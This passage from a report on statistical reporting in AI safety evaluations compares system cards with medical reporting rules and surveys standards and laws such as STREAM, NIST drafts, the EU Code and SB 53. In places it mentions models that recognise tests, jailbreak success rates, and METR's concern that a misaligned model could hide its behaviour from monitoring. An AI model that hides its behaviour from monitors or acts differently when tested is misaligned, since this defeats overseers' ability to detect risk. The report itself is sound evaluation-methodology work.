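The second condition is measurement validity, which means the test has to measure what the researchers say it measures. The judge is a stand-in for the real criterion, such as whether a reply breaks the developer's policy, and may apply it badly. The criterion itself can also be poor. If researchers defined a dangerous reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly and learn nothing about safety. Refusal is a more sensible criterion, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that other researchers increasingly question whether refusing harmful prompts is the same as being safe.

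They therefore want researchers to state what counts as success, what range of harmful goals the test represents, and what resources and information the attacker has. A developer that tests two of its own models with the same prompts, judge and number of attempts avoids many of these problems. Comparisons between companies are much riskier. OpenAI, for example, reports that Astra had a 42.4% success rate on ExploitGym. The Chinese developer Z.ai reports the number of ExploitGym tasks that its GLM-5.3 solved under time limits adjusted for each model's speed, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

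Kaur objects that this analysis is only qualitative and doesn't measure how much evidence is missing or separate the problems that more data would solve from those it wouldn't. That is a fair description, but a tester doesn't need new statistics to find out that two studies used different numbers of attempts.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers also publish broader arguments about risk, in which test scores are only part of the evidence. Anthropic's August report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary. Anthropic defends the rating by arguing, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, partly because of the company's experience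 with earlier models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

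The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions stayed the same.

Very little of this disagreement is about statistics. Anthropic could have put an interval around every score, and METR would still have doubted that the methods could detect a dangerous model. Sample sizes would help readers judge some of the supporting evidence, such as Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring. A detection rate based on 20 staged incidents deserves less trust than one based on 2,000. But a misaligned model might hide its behaviour well enough to be harder to detect than the staged incidents, and staging more of them wouldn't solve that.

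METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the company's best task-based tests in this area had become saturated. More runs of a saturated test wouldn't show which side of the threshold a model is on.

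Clear reporting doesn't guarantee a strong argument, either. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but METR still wanted more analysis in places.

### Would the missing numbers have helped?

Supporters of compulsory reporting can accept all of this and reply that an interval is necessary but not sufficient. Medicine works this way. Researchers who combine the results of several trials look at each trial's confidence interval and make a separate judgement about bias. A widely used tool from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers five sources of bias:

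- how the researchers assigned patients to treatments
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing results
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- whether they chose which results to report after seeing them

QUADAS-2, a similar tool for studies of diagnostic tests, would suit AI benchmarks better. Reviewers use it to judge how researchers selected patients and carried out the test, how reliable the reference standard is, and whether any patients were left out. For a benchmark, the equivalents are the choice of prompts, the elicitation, the grader and any discarded runs. Under GRADE, a system for rating a body of medical evidence, imprecision is only one of five main reasons to lower confidence in a result. Another is bias in the studies, so even a very narrow interval isn't enough for a high rating.

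Judgements about risk of bias look more exact than they are. Minozzi and colleagues found in 2020 that trained reviewers using Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool often disagreed with each other. Reviewers of AI evaluations would probably disagree at least as much, since they have less experience of which biases matter most.

The worry about false precision also applies to a score without an interval, since a bare "62.7%" looks exact to a tenth of a point. Still, readers may take "95% confidence" to cover every kind of error. Developers could reduce that risk by stating beside the interval that it covers only sampling error, and by listing the main biases they know about. Where they can estimate a bias, such as a grader's mistakes, they can correct the score and widen the interval.

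The table goes back over the cases and asks whether a sample size or an interval would have exposed the problem.

| Case | Would a sample size or interval expose it? | What else would readers need? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few disguised prompts | Partly, if the developer gives separate results for each type | An estimate of the mix in real use |
| o3 and o1 both at 59% | No | Results on the recommended format |
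| Astra at 62.7% or 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 | No | The harness, and results with a stronger one |
| Mythos 5 on 38 tasks | Partly, because readers can see that the test is small | A statement that the tasks were too easy to find a limit |
| Astra at 100% on ExploitBench | No | Results on newly discovered flaws |
| Models that recognise tests | No | Evidence from real use |
| Jailbreaks at 65% and 40% | Partly, if the report states the attempts per prompt | The success criterion and the attack conditions |

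In the three "partly" cases, the counts are more useful than the interval. Readers can spot a difference in attempts per prompt if both reports state the numbers of prompts and attempts, but not if they give only a percentage and its interval.

These cases are a poor guide to how often bias is the larger problem, because critics tend to pick examples in which it is large. Random error was important in Active Site's laboratory trial, where only nine people completed the core tasks, and in Irregular's comparison on ten attack tasks. Small tests of rare skills often have both bias and random error.

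Disclosing the set-up doesn't always reveal a bias either. OpenAI stated which format of the virology test it had used for o3, but readers couldn't tell that this format obscured a difference between the models until SecureBio ran the harder format.

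## What do AI standards and laws already ask for?

The documents with the most exact statistical wording are voluntary. The American state laws that carry fines require summaries of results but don't mention sample sizes or confidence intervals. The European Union's code of practice falls in between. It mentions statistics only as examples, and the detailed results go into a report that the public doesn't see.

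### STREAM, a checklist for model reports

The closest equivalent to CONSORT for system cards is the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three developers' reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which cites CONSORT as a precedent. Several of them work for organisations that test models, including METR and SecureBio.

STREAM has 28 criteria. On most of them, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and a full point for meeting a longer one. The table shows the criteria that matter most for statistics.

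| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The number of unique questions or tasks the model faced | If these were part of a longer test, its full length and how the developer chose them |
| Uncertainty | A suitable measure, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its level | The number of runs, and figures in text, a table or a labelled graph |
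| Score thresholds | Whether any score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the skill | The scores in question, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Human comparison | The number of people, their qualifications and their results | How the developer recruited them, and the uncertainty in their results |
| AI grader | Whether anyone checked it against people or another grader | A statistic for how often they agreed |

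OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, but gave no confidence interval. This result would probably get full credit for the number of items and none for uncertainty. A report can also get half a point for uncertainty without stating the number of runs.

STREAM asks developers to state their sample sizes but not to justify them. McCaslin and colleagues want the number of items reported partly because it helps readers judge whether a test has enough statistical power, but no criterion asks for a power calculation or sets a minimum number of questions.

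Developers can choose their own measure of uncertainty, so an interval may cover only repeated runs of the same questions, or it may also cover other questions of the same kind. One of the checklist's own model answers has this ambiguity. It describes an invented AI model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The interval seems to cover only the variation between runs, because dividing the standard deviation of 8.2 points by √10 and doubling the result gives the reported margin of 5.2 points. An interval that also covered other questions would be wider, probably much wider, because the invented test seems to have only about 33 questions (seven extra right answers raised the score by 21.5 points).

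McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They had five people score two real model reports against a late draft of their criteria, then reworded the criteria that the scorers had interpreted differently. They also wanted to avoid adding much work, and many of their own sample answers took only a few sentences. A developer that considers a detail too dangerous to publish can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead without losing marks. McCaslin and colleagues flag example questions and methods of getting around safeguards as possibly sensitive, but not the number of test items or the confidence interval.

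The STREAM checklist covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological skill. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, but warn that it isn't sufficient for uplift studies or for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it properly, just as a trial of 12 patients can satisfy CONSORT. Nobody enforces STREAM, so a developer that ignores it risks only a poor score if someone checks its report.

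### Drafts from the US standards institute

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI developers on testing. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's purpose as "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices, and names technical staff at developers, users of AI and outside evaluators as the main audience. Public comments closed on 31 March. NIST had probably not finished the document by July, because an international group of government institutes was still linking to the January draft in guidance that month.

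*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends quantifying uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The draft, as quoted by Princeton University researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), also separates variation in the model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions, a distinction that STREAM leaves open.

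The draft also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The wording is weak, but the request is valuable because item-level results let readers calculate a paired confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores.

The draft treats the number of runs per question as a balance between cost and uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want to make several runs a basic requirement. They used five per task in their own study of 14 models. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always fail on the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, or it might fail on different tasks each time. Running each task only once can't distinguish between the two cases.

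NIST has also drafted a text on documenting datasets and models, which it plans to propose to private standards bodies as a voluntary standard. It has published AI 800-3, the statistical report that compares ways of calculating intervals. In November 2026 it released a first draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.

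### Advice from the network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is made up of government AI institutes, and its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Canada. For automated tests, its *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to give "appropriate uncertainty quantification" with their results, such as a confidence interval, a standard error or a Bayesian credible interval.

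It goes further than STREAM on sample size. It says evaluators should use power analysis "where possible" to decide how many questions they need, and should run each question several times. The network also recognises that outside evaluators often have small budgets, and leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice.

The network also advises testers not to report results on questions they used to adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's best performance, because the score would probably be too high. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result, though it notes that a very large test wouldn't need to set aside so much for tuning. On a 200-question test, that leaves 40 to 60 questions for the final result, so it would be wrong to report a sample size of 200. A score of 82% on 50 questions has a 95%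 interval from about 69% to 90%, compared with 76% to 87% on all 200.

The document excludes much of what a system card reports: tests of safeguards, tests of models acting as agents, uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The network says, however, that many of the document's practices also suit agents. OpenAI's 0% result for GPT-6 Astra on the planted bait falls under two of these exclusions. STREAM doesn't apply to that result either, because the test isn't about chemistry or biology.

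*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) in a related series, makes the firmest statement on intervals. It proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula.

ISED then compares the model with another that scores 87, and notes that the intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant, but the conclusion is right here, because even if the second model got every question right that the first did, plus four more, the p-value would be 0.125.

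The Canadian blog post, which is not binding, also lists what evaluators may need to withhold, such as dangerous test questions, working jailbreaks, and questions that developers could use for training. The list does not include sample sizes or confidence intervals. The post warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming, and suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to the risk.

### AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators

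The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations that includes METR, has written AEF-1, a standard for evaluations by outsiders. It mainly covers the terms on which evaluators work, including their independence from the developer, their access to the model and how openly they can report. These terms affect how much a reader can trust a sample size. If a developer can choose which of an evaluator's tests appear in the system card, a result from 1,000 trials may be the most flattering of several. AEF-1 is voluntary, although evaluators could refuse to work with a developer that won't meet its conditions.

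### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while others have to show this another way.

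Appendix 3 of the Code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out. Internal validity means that a result is true of the test setting and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. The Code's examples of how a developer might show this include "large enough sample sizes", measuring "statistical significance and statistical power", and keeping test questions out of the training data.

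These are only examples, so a developer could skip the power calculation and defend a test's internal validity on other grounds. The Code sets no figure for "large enough" and no confidence level.

The Code also has very different reporting rules for the regulator and the public. Developers that sign it give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the EU market. They have to explain in detail why they consider the risks acceptable, including what safety margins they left for uncertainty. A developer could base such a margin on the upper end of a confidence interval, as the FDA once did for diabetes drugs, but the Code doesn't require this.

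The Model Report also has to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can show an official what a test was like, but they help little in checking a harm rate. If a model misbehaves in 5% of cases, there is a 77% chance that none of the five samples will show it.

The Code requires developers to tell the public much less than they tell the AI Office. They have to publish a summarised version of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to include "high-level descriptions of the systemic risk assessment results". A developer could therefore give the AI Office every count and confidence interval, publish only percentages, and still comply with the Code.

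The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Model Reports are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether developers give the AI Office better statistics than they publish in their system cards.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they have to publish a transparency report with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and "the results of those assessments". They also have to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't ask for sample sizes,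 confidence intervals or reasons for choosing a sample size, and a summary that gave only percentages could satisfy it.

The law could still affect statistical reporting in two indirect ways. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company whose framework promised to report sample sizes would have a legal reason to keep the promise. The framework also has to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If NIST finished its guidance on benchmarks and the industry adopted it, a developer would find it harder to explain why it ignored the parts on uncertainty.

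SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This probably wouldn't cover an accurate 0% result reported without the number of trials, especially since the law protects some good-faith statements by developers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York came closer to a rule covering sample sizes. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. Replicating a test properly requires knowing how many questions or attempts it involved. But the duty was to keep records, so readers of a system card might not have seen them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's SB 53, which emphasizes published frameworks and summaries. Like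 SB 53, the amended law sets no statistical standard. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The US federal framework

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models on 3 August 2026. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) describes it as a way to test models' hacking abilities, completed weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding details.

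The framework may therefore contain detailed statistical requirements or none. Even detailed requirements would not help readers of a system card, because only the government and the developers can read them.

Developers may also be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. A government with that much influence could insist on a minimum sample size without passing a law, much as the FDA could with its recommendations to drug companies.

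### The texts side by side

| Text | Sample size | Interval | Reason for the sample size | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1 (2025) | Number of items; number of runs for full credit | Yes, with its level, or another measure of uncertainty | No | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026 draft) | Runs per question are among the settings it covers | Confidence interval or standard error | Balances the number of runs against cost | Voluntary |
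| NAAIMES best practice (2026) | Evaluators document the number of runs per question | Standard error, confidence interval or credible interval | Power analysis "where possible" | Advice to outside evaluators |
| ISED's post | Not specifically | Yes, for "almost all evaluations" | No | Advice |
| AEF-1 | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Voluntary |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | "Large enough", as an example | Significance and power, as examples | Not specifically | Voluntary to sign, but supports legal duties backed by fines |
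| EU Code, public summary | No | No | No | The same |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | Law from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal framework (2026) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Officially voluntary |

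## Would making these numbers compulsory improve AI safety reports?

Medical reporting rules have made papers more complete mainly where someone checked the papers or had power over their authors. There is much less evidence that the rules improved the research itself or the conclusions people drew from it. A developer that publishes its own system card has no editor to satisfy, so medicine's experience with checking and enforcement is at least as relevant to AI safety reports as the wording of its checklists.

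### Journals that endorsed CONSORT

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. The review compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Adequate descriptions of how researchers set the sample size were 1.61 times as common in the endorsing journals (99% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.29). The endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were significant at the strict 1% level the reviewers chose.

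None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so they can't show that endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorsed CONSORT may already have had stricter editors or more experienced authors. On the other hand, endorsement often meant little. A journal counted as an endorser even if its instructions only recommended CONSORT, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether editors enforced it. Three of the review's five authors also helped to lead CONSORT, though they were frank about these weaknesses.

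Comparisons over time have a similar problem. *The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) compared 519 trials from December 2000 with 616 from December 2006. The share of reports that mentioned a sample size calculation rose from about 27% to 45%, an increase of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 23). A revised CONSORT guideline came out in 2001, but many other things changed in those six years, so the revision may not explain the rise.

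The median trial with separate treatment groups had 80 participants in both years, so the trials did not get bigger. CONSORT doesn't set a minimum sample size, so this doesn't mean it failed, but people who want larger AI safety tests shouldn't expect a reporting rule to produce them.

Many of the reported calculations were also poor. In *Reporting of sample size calculation in randomised controlled trials* (2009), Charles, Giraudeau and colleagues examined 215 trials from six leading journals. Only 5% had no calculation, but 43% left out at least one figure needed to redo it. Where the researchers could recalculate the target sample size, their result differed from the trial's stated target by more than 10% in 30% of cases. Only 34% of the trials had a complete and accurate calculation with a realistic assumption about the control group.

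Some researchers work backwards, adjusting their assumptions until the sample size formula gives the number of patients they can recruit. Statisticians call this the "sample size samba". Charles and colleagues couldn't measure how common it was from published papers. They concluded that researchers, reviewers and editors did not take the sample size calculation seriously, and suggested that journals either make the calculations more transparent or perhaps stop asking for them.

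Reporting did not improve steadily after that. *Reporting of statistical sample size calculations in publications of trials* cites a finding that only one in four reports of COVID-19 trials included a complete calculation. In the 2025 version of CONSORT, Hopewell and colleagues still described trial reports as inadequate.

This is a reason for AI reporting rules to treat a count differently from a justification of the sample size. Readers can see whether a system card reports a count such as "0 of 60", and anyone with the test logs can check it. But a developer whose budget allowed 60 attempts can usually find assumptions that make 60 look like the right number.

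### Randomised tests of editorial checks

Several research teams have tested editorial policies by applying them to a random half of the manuscripts, and most of the policies had little effect.

In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (2019), Hair, Macleod and colleagues tested the ARRIVE checklist for animal research at the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked half of the authors to complete the checklist and say where in the paper each item appeared, but nobody checked their answers against the paper. No manuscript in either group complied fully, though that is a demanding standard. Compliance improved on only one of 38 sub-items, how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52% to 74%.

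In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016), Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues gave authors a CONSORT checklist tailored to their type of trial. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023), Speich, Mann and colleagues emailed peer reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items. They ran one experiment on trial results and another on trial plans.

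In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) tested a more intensive intervention. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked each manuscript for eight items and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. The table puts the results on a common scale, the percentage of checked items that authors reported adequately.

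| What the journal did | Manuscripts analysed | Change in items reported adequately (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave authors a tailored checklist | 197 | +4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Reminded reviewers of trial results | 243 | +2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminded reviewers of trial plans | 178 | +0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Had an expert check the manuscript and request changes | 24 | +18 points (4 to 32) |

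The intervals for the three milder policies rule out an improvement of much more than 10 points. The expert check worked better, and reporting of effect sizes and their precision was among the items that improved most. The check averaged 87 minutes per manuscript. Every author who was asked for a revision returned it on time.

This last experiment was small, with one journal and one checker. Editors also rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate the final scores for those six. The benefit disappeared under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing scores, though those assumptions were far-fetched. Still, the experiment is the best available evidence that a reporting rule works when somebody reads the report and asks for the missing numbers.

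The test of tailored checklists had to exclude 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because they were not reports of randomised trials. Authors and editors had misjudged which papers the checklist applied to. If an AI rule covered only "safety evaluations" and developers decided which of their tests counted, they could make similar mistakes or deliberately leave some tests out.

### Editors who insisted on confidence intervals

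In the 1980s the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, then an assistant editor of the *American Journal of Public Health*, told authors revising their papers to remove all references to statistical significance. *Editors Can Lead Researchers to Confidence Intervals, but Can't Make Them Think* (Fidler, Thomason and colleagues, 2004) studied 594 articles from that journal and 110 from *Epidemiology*, where Rothman later applied an even stricter policy.

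The share of articles in the public health journal that relied only on p-values fell from 63% in 1982, two years before Rothman started, to 6% in 1986. The share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and intervals were becoming more common throughout medicine, so some of the change might have happened anyway. But such a large change in four years is unlikely to be a coincidence when an editor who could reject papers was demanding it.

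Fidler and colleagues found that authors reported confidence intervals but seldom referred to them when drawing conclusions. The research blog Data Colada found the same problem in ten recent psychology papers that used software that reports intervals instead of p-values. All ten used the interval only to check whether it included zero, and none discussed the size of the effect or its precision. One concluded that there was no effect because the interval included zero, although it also included large effects.

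Some authors may have been right to ignore confidence intervals when comparing groups. Researchers often put an interval around each group's average, and such an interval doesn't directly show whether the groups differ.

The numbers can be useful even when the developer reporting them ignores them. A developer might report "0 of 60 (upper bound 5%)" and then write "the model never did this". A journalist or a rival could point out that the true rate could be as high as 5%, which nobody could work out if the report gave only 0%.

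### What happened when the law required results

The US law on posting trial results, described earlier, is the closest medical equivalent to a compulsory rule for developers, because it doesn't depend on journals. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% reported results within the one-year deadline, and 64% did when late reports are included.

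Little had changed by 2026. On 30 March the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. Citeline, a trade publisher, reported that 29.6% of trials had no results, according to an internal analysis. It also warned that some of the messages had gone to people who were complying. Lawyers quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, said they had seen little enforcement in the past.

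Compliance was much better where companies needed FDA approval. Among trials behind newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs, *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* found posted results for 10 of the 101 that predated the law and all 41 that the law covered. For high-risk heart devices, *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found a rise from 15% to 84%.

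These are also before-and-after comparisons, and journals began requiring registration at about the same time. But a general trend is unlikely to explain increases as large as 10% to 100% and 15% to 84%. The contrast with the 29.6% suggests that a legal duty works best when its enforcer also makes a decision the company cares about.

The posted results were often incomplete or inconsistent. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the registry with articles in prominent journals and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74% of trials. According to *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value for the first main outcome. Trials that gave neither seemed much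 less likely to have statistically significant results. We would expect this if researchers left out the statistics more often when the result was disappointing, although there could be innocent reasons for it.

### The error-bar question at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has required authors to submit a checklist with their papers since 2021. The organisers can reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. Under the guidance, authors should state what the bars represent and which sources of variation they cover.

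The organisers require authors to say whether they report error bars, but authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The instructions give the cost of computing as an example of an acceptable reason.

There seems to be no controlled study of whether the NeurIPS checklist's question about error bars led authors to report them more often. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau and colleagues describe how authors answered an earlier version of the checklist, from 2019. Authors said that 87% of submissions clearly defined the statistics they used, but marked error bars as "not applicable" for 36%. Pineau and colleagues found the 36% figure surprising, since only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical.

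The survey by Bean and colleagues is also discouraging, because about 16% of the benchmark papers it covered used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. This makes it unlikely that the checklist had a large effect across the field, although the survey can't isolate that effect because it included other conferences and papers from before 2021.

NeurIPS has tried automating checklist review. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues had a language model review the checklists of 234 papers whose authors volunteered. More than 70% of the authors who responded found it useful, but the assistant gave better scores when the researchers tried to deceive it with invented justifications. A similar tool could easily find missing sample sizes in system cards, but a person would still have to judge the reasons given for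 omitting them.

### METR's time horizons

METR publishes wide confidence intervals for its time horizons, though no rule requires it to. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, then attempts at each task, so that similar tasks would not count as independent evidence.

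In late 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR did not think the upper end reflected the model's actual abilities, because the test had too few long tasks to set a good upper limit.

Many people reacted only to the central estimate, which was the highest that METR had published. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2026) described some of the more dramatic reactions, then used METR's interval to explain that the model might manage only two-hour tasks reliably, or tasks of up to 20 hours. The Decoder's later headline about Claude Mythos Preview also stressed how hard that model was to measure.

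In these examples, commentators corrected an overconfident reading with numbers the tester had supplied, though the examples can't show what readers would have concluded without the intervals. They also suggest that the interval needs a sentence of explanation beside it, because a reader who took "up to 20 hours" as a forecast would have misunderstood METR.

### Arguments for compulsion

McCaslin and colleagues argue that readers need enough detail to check developers' claims because companies in other industries have misled the public about safety. One of their examples is Merck, which they say obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI developers choose the tests, run most of them, and write the report, and they profit if the model looks safe enough to release.

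Requiring sample sizes for every result would save readers from having to guess why a developer left some out. A developer could fairly reply that nobody has shown that AI companies omit them in order to mislead. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives exact counts for some unflattering results and omits them for some flattering ones, but it also does the reverse. Whatever the company's motives, readers need the sample size to interpret the 0% result.

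Another argument for a rule is that following it should take little extra work. Kaur points out that developers already have the basic counts, since nobody can calculate a percentage without them. McCaslin and colleagues add that a common standard could save time. Several teams often work on a report under commercial pressure, and a template would spare them from deciding what to include each time.

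Opponents can fairly say that some of the numbers take a lot of work to produce, such as an interval that allows for a grader's mistakes. This is a reason to start with the counts, which take almost no work to report, and to ask for the harder calculations only for results that support a decision about release or safeguards.

Supporters also worry about selective omission, on which the medical evidence is suggestive but thin. Before the law, 29 of the trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs did not have a clearly positive result, and researchers left 17 of these unpublished or published them with a misleading interpretation. After the law, they did so with one of six such trials. With so few trials in the second group, chance could account for the improvement (p is about 0.09).

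A developer could follow a rule about published results and still leave out a test whose results were embarrassing. Medicine addresses this problem by registering trials, so that anyone can see when a registered trial has no results. AI developers have no such registry. They could list their safety tests before running them, perhaps in confidence, and then account for each one in the system card.

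### Arguments against compulsion

Experience with medical reporting guidelines gives critics good reason to expect box-ticking. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 18 publications whose authors said they had followed the ARRIVE guidelines and found that none had followed them fully. Some authors had marked relevant animal welfare information as "not relevant" on their checklists. AI developers could treat a statistical checklist the same way.

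The experiments suggest having someone check reports against a short checklist. Hair and colleagues judged papers on more than 100 questions, while the expert in Blanco's experiment concentrated on eight. In a day or two, a reviewer could probably check the number of items, runs and failures and the interval for the main results of a system card.

Canada's industry ministry warned that rigid rules could encourage gaming, and confidence intervals are easy to game. A developer that needs a narrower interval can ask the same few questions many more times and count every answer as independent. This takes much less work than writing new questions, but readers learn much less from it. Developers would benefit from doing this under a rule that required only "the sample size". If they also had to report how many different questions they used and how many times they ran each one, readers could see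 the repetition.

Methods also change faster than regulations, so a law that named one formula would soon be out of date. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" because the science of evaluation is still developing. The usual solution is for the law to require the counts and a suitable interval, while a technical body keeps the guidance on methods up to date. The meaning of a participant count has not changed since 1996, even though CONSORT has had four versions in that time.

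Security is a more serious concern, because a report on a dangerous test could tell an attacker which model to use and how. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has proposed rules for biological tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three groups:

- The public can see the general method, the model's accuracy, human scores for comparison, and limitations such as low statistical power.
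- Trusted experts and agencies can also see detailed methods and fully specified threat models, which describe how an attack might happen.
- Only those who need to act on them, such as the developer or a national security agency, can see specific weaknesses that someone could exploit.

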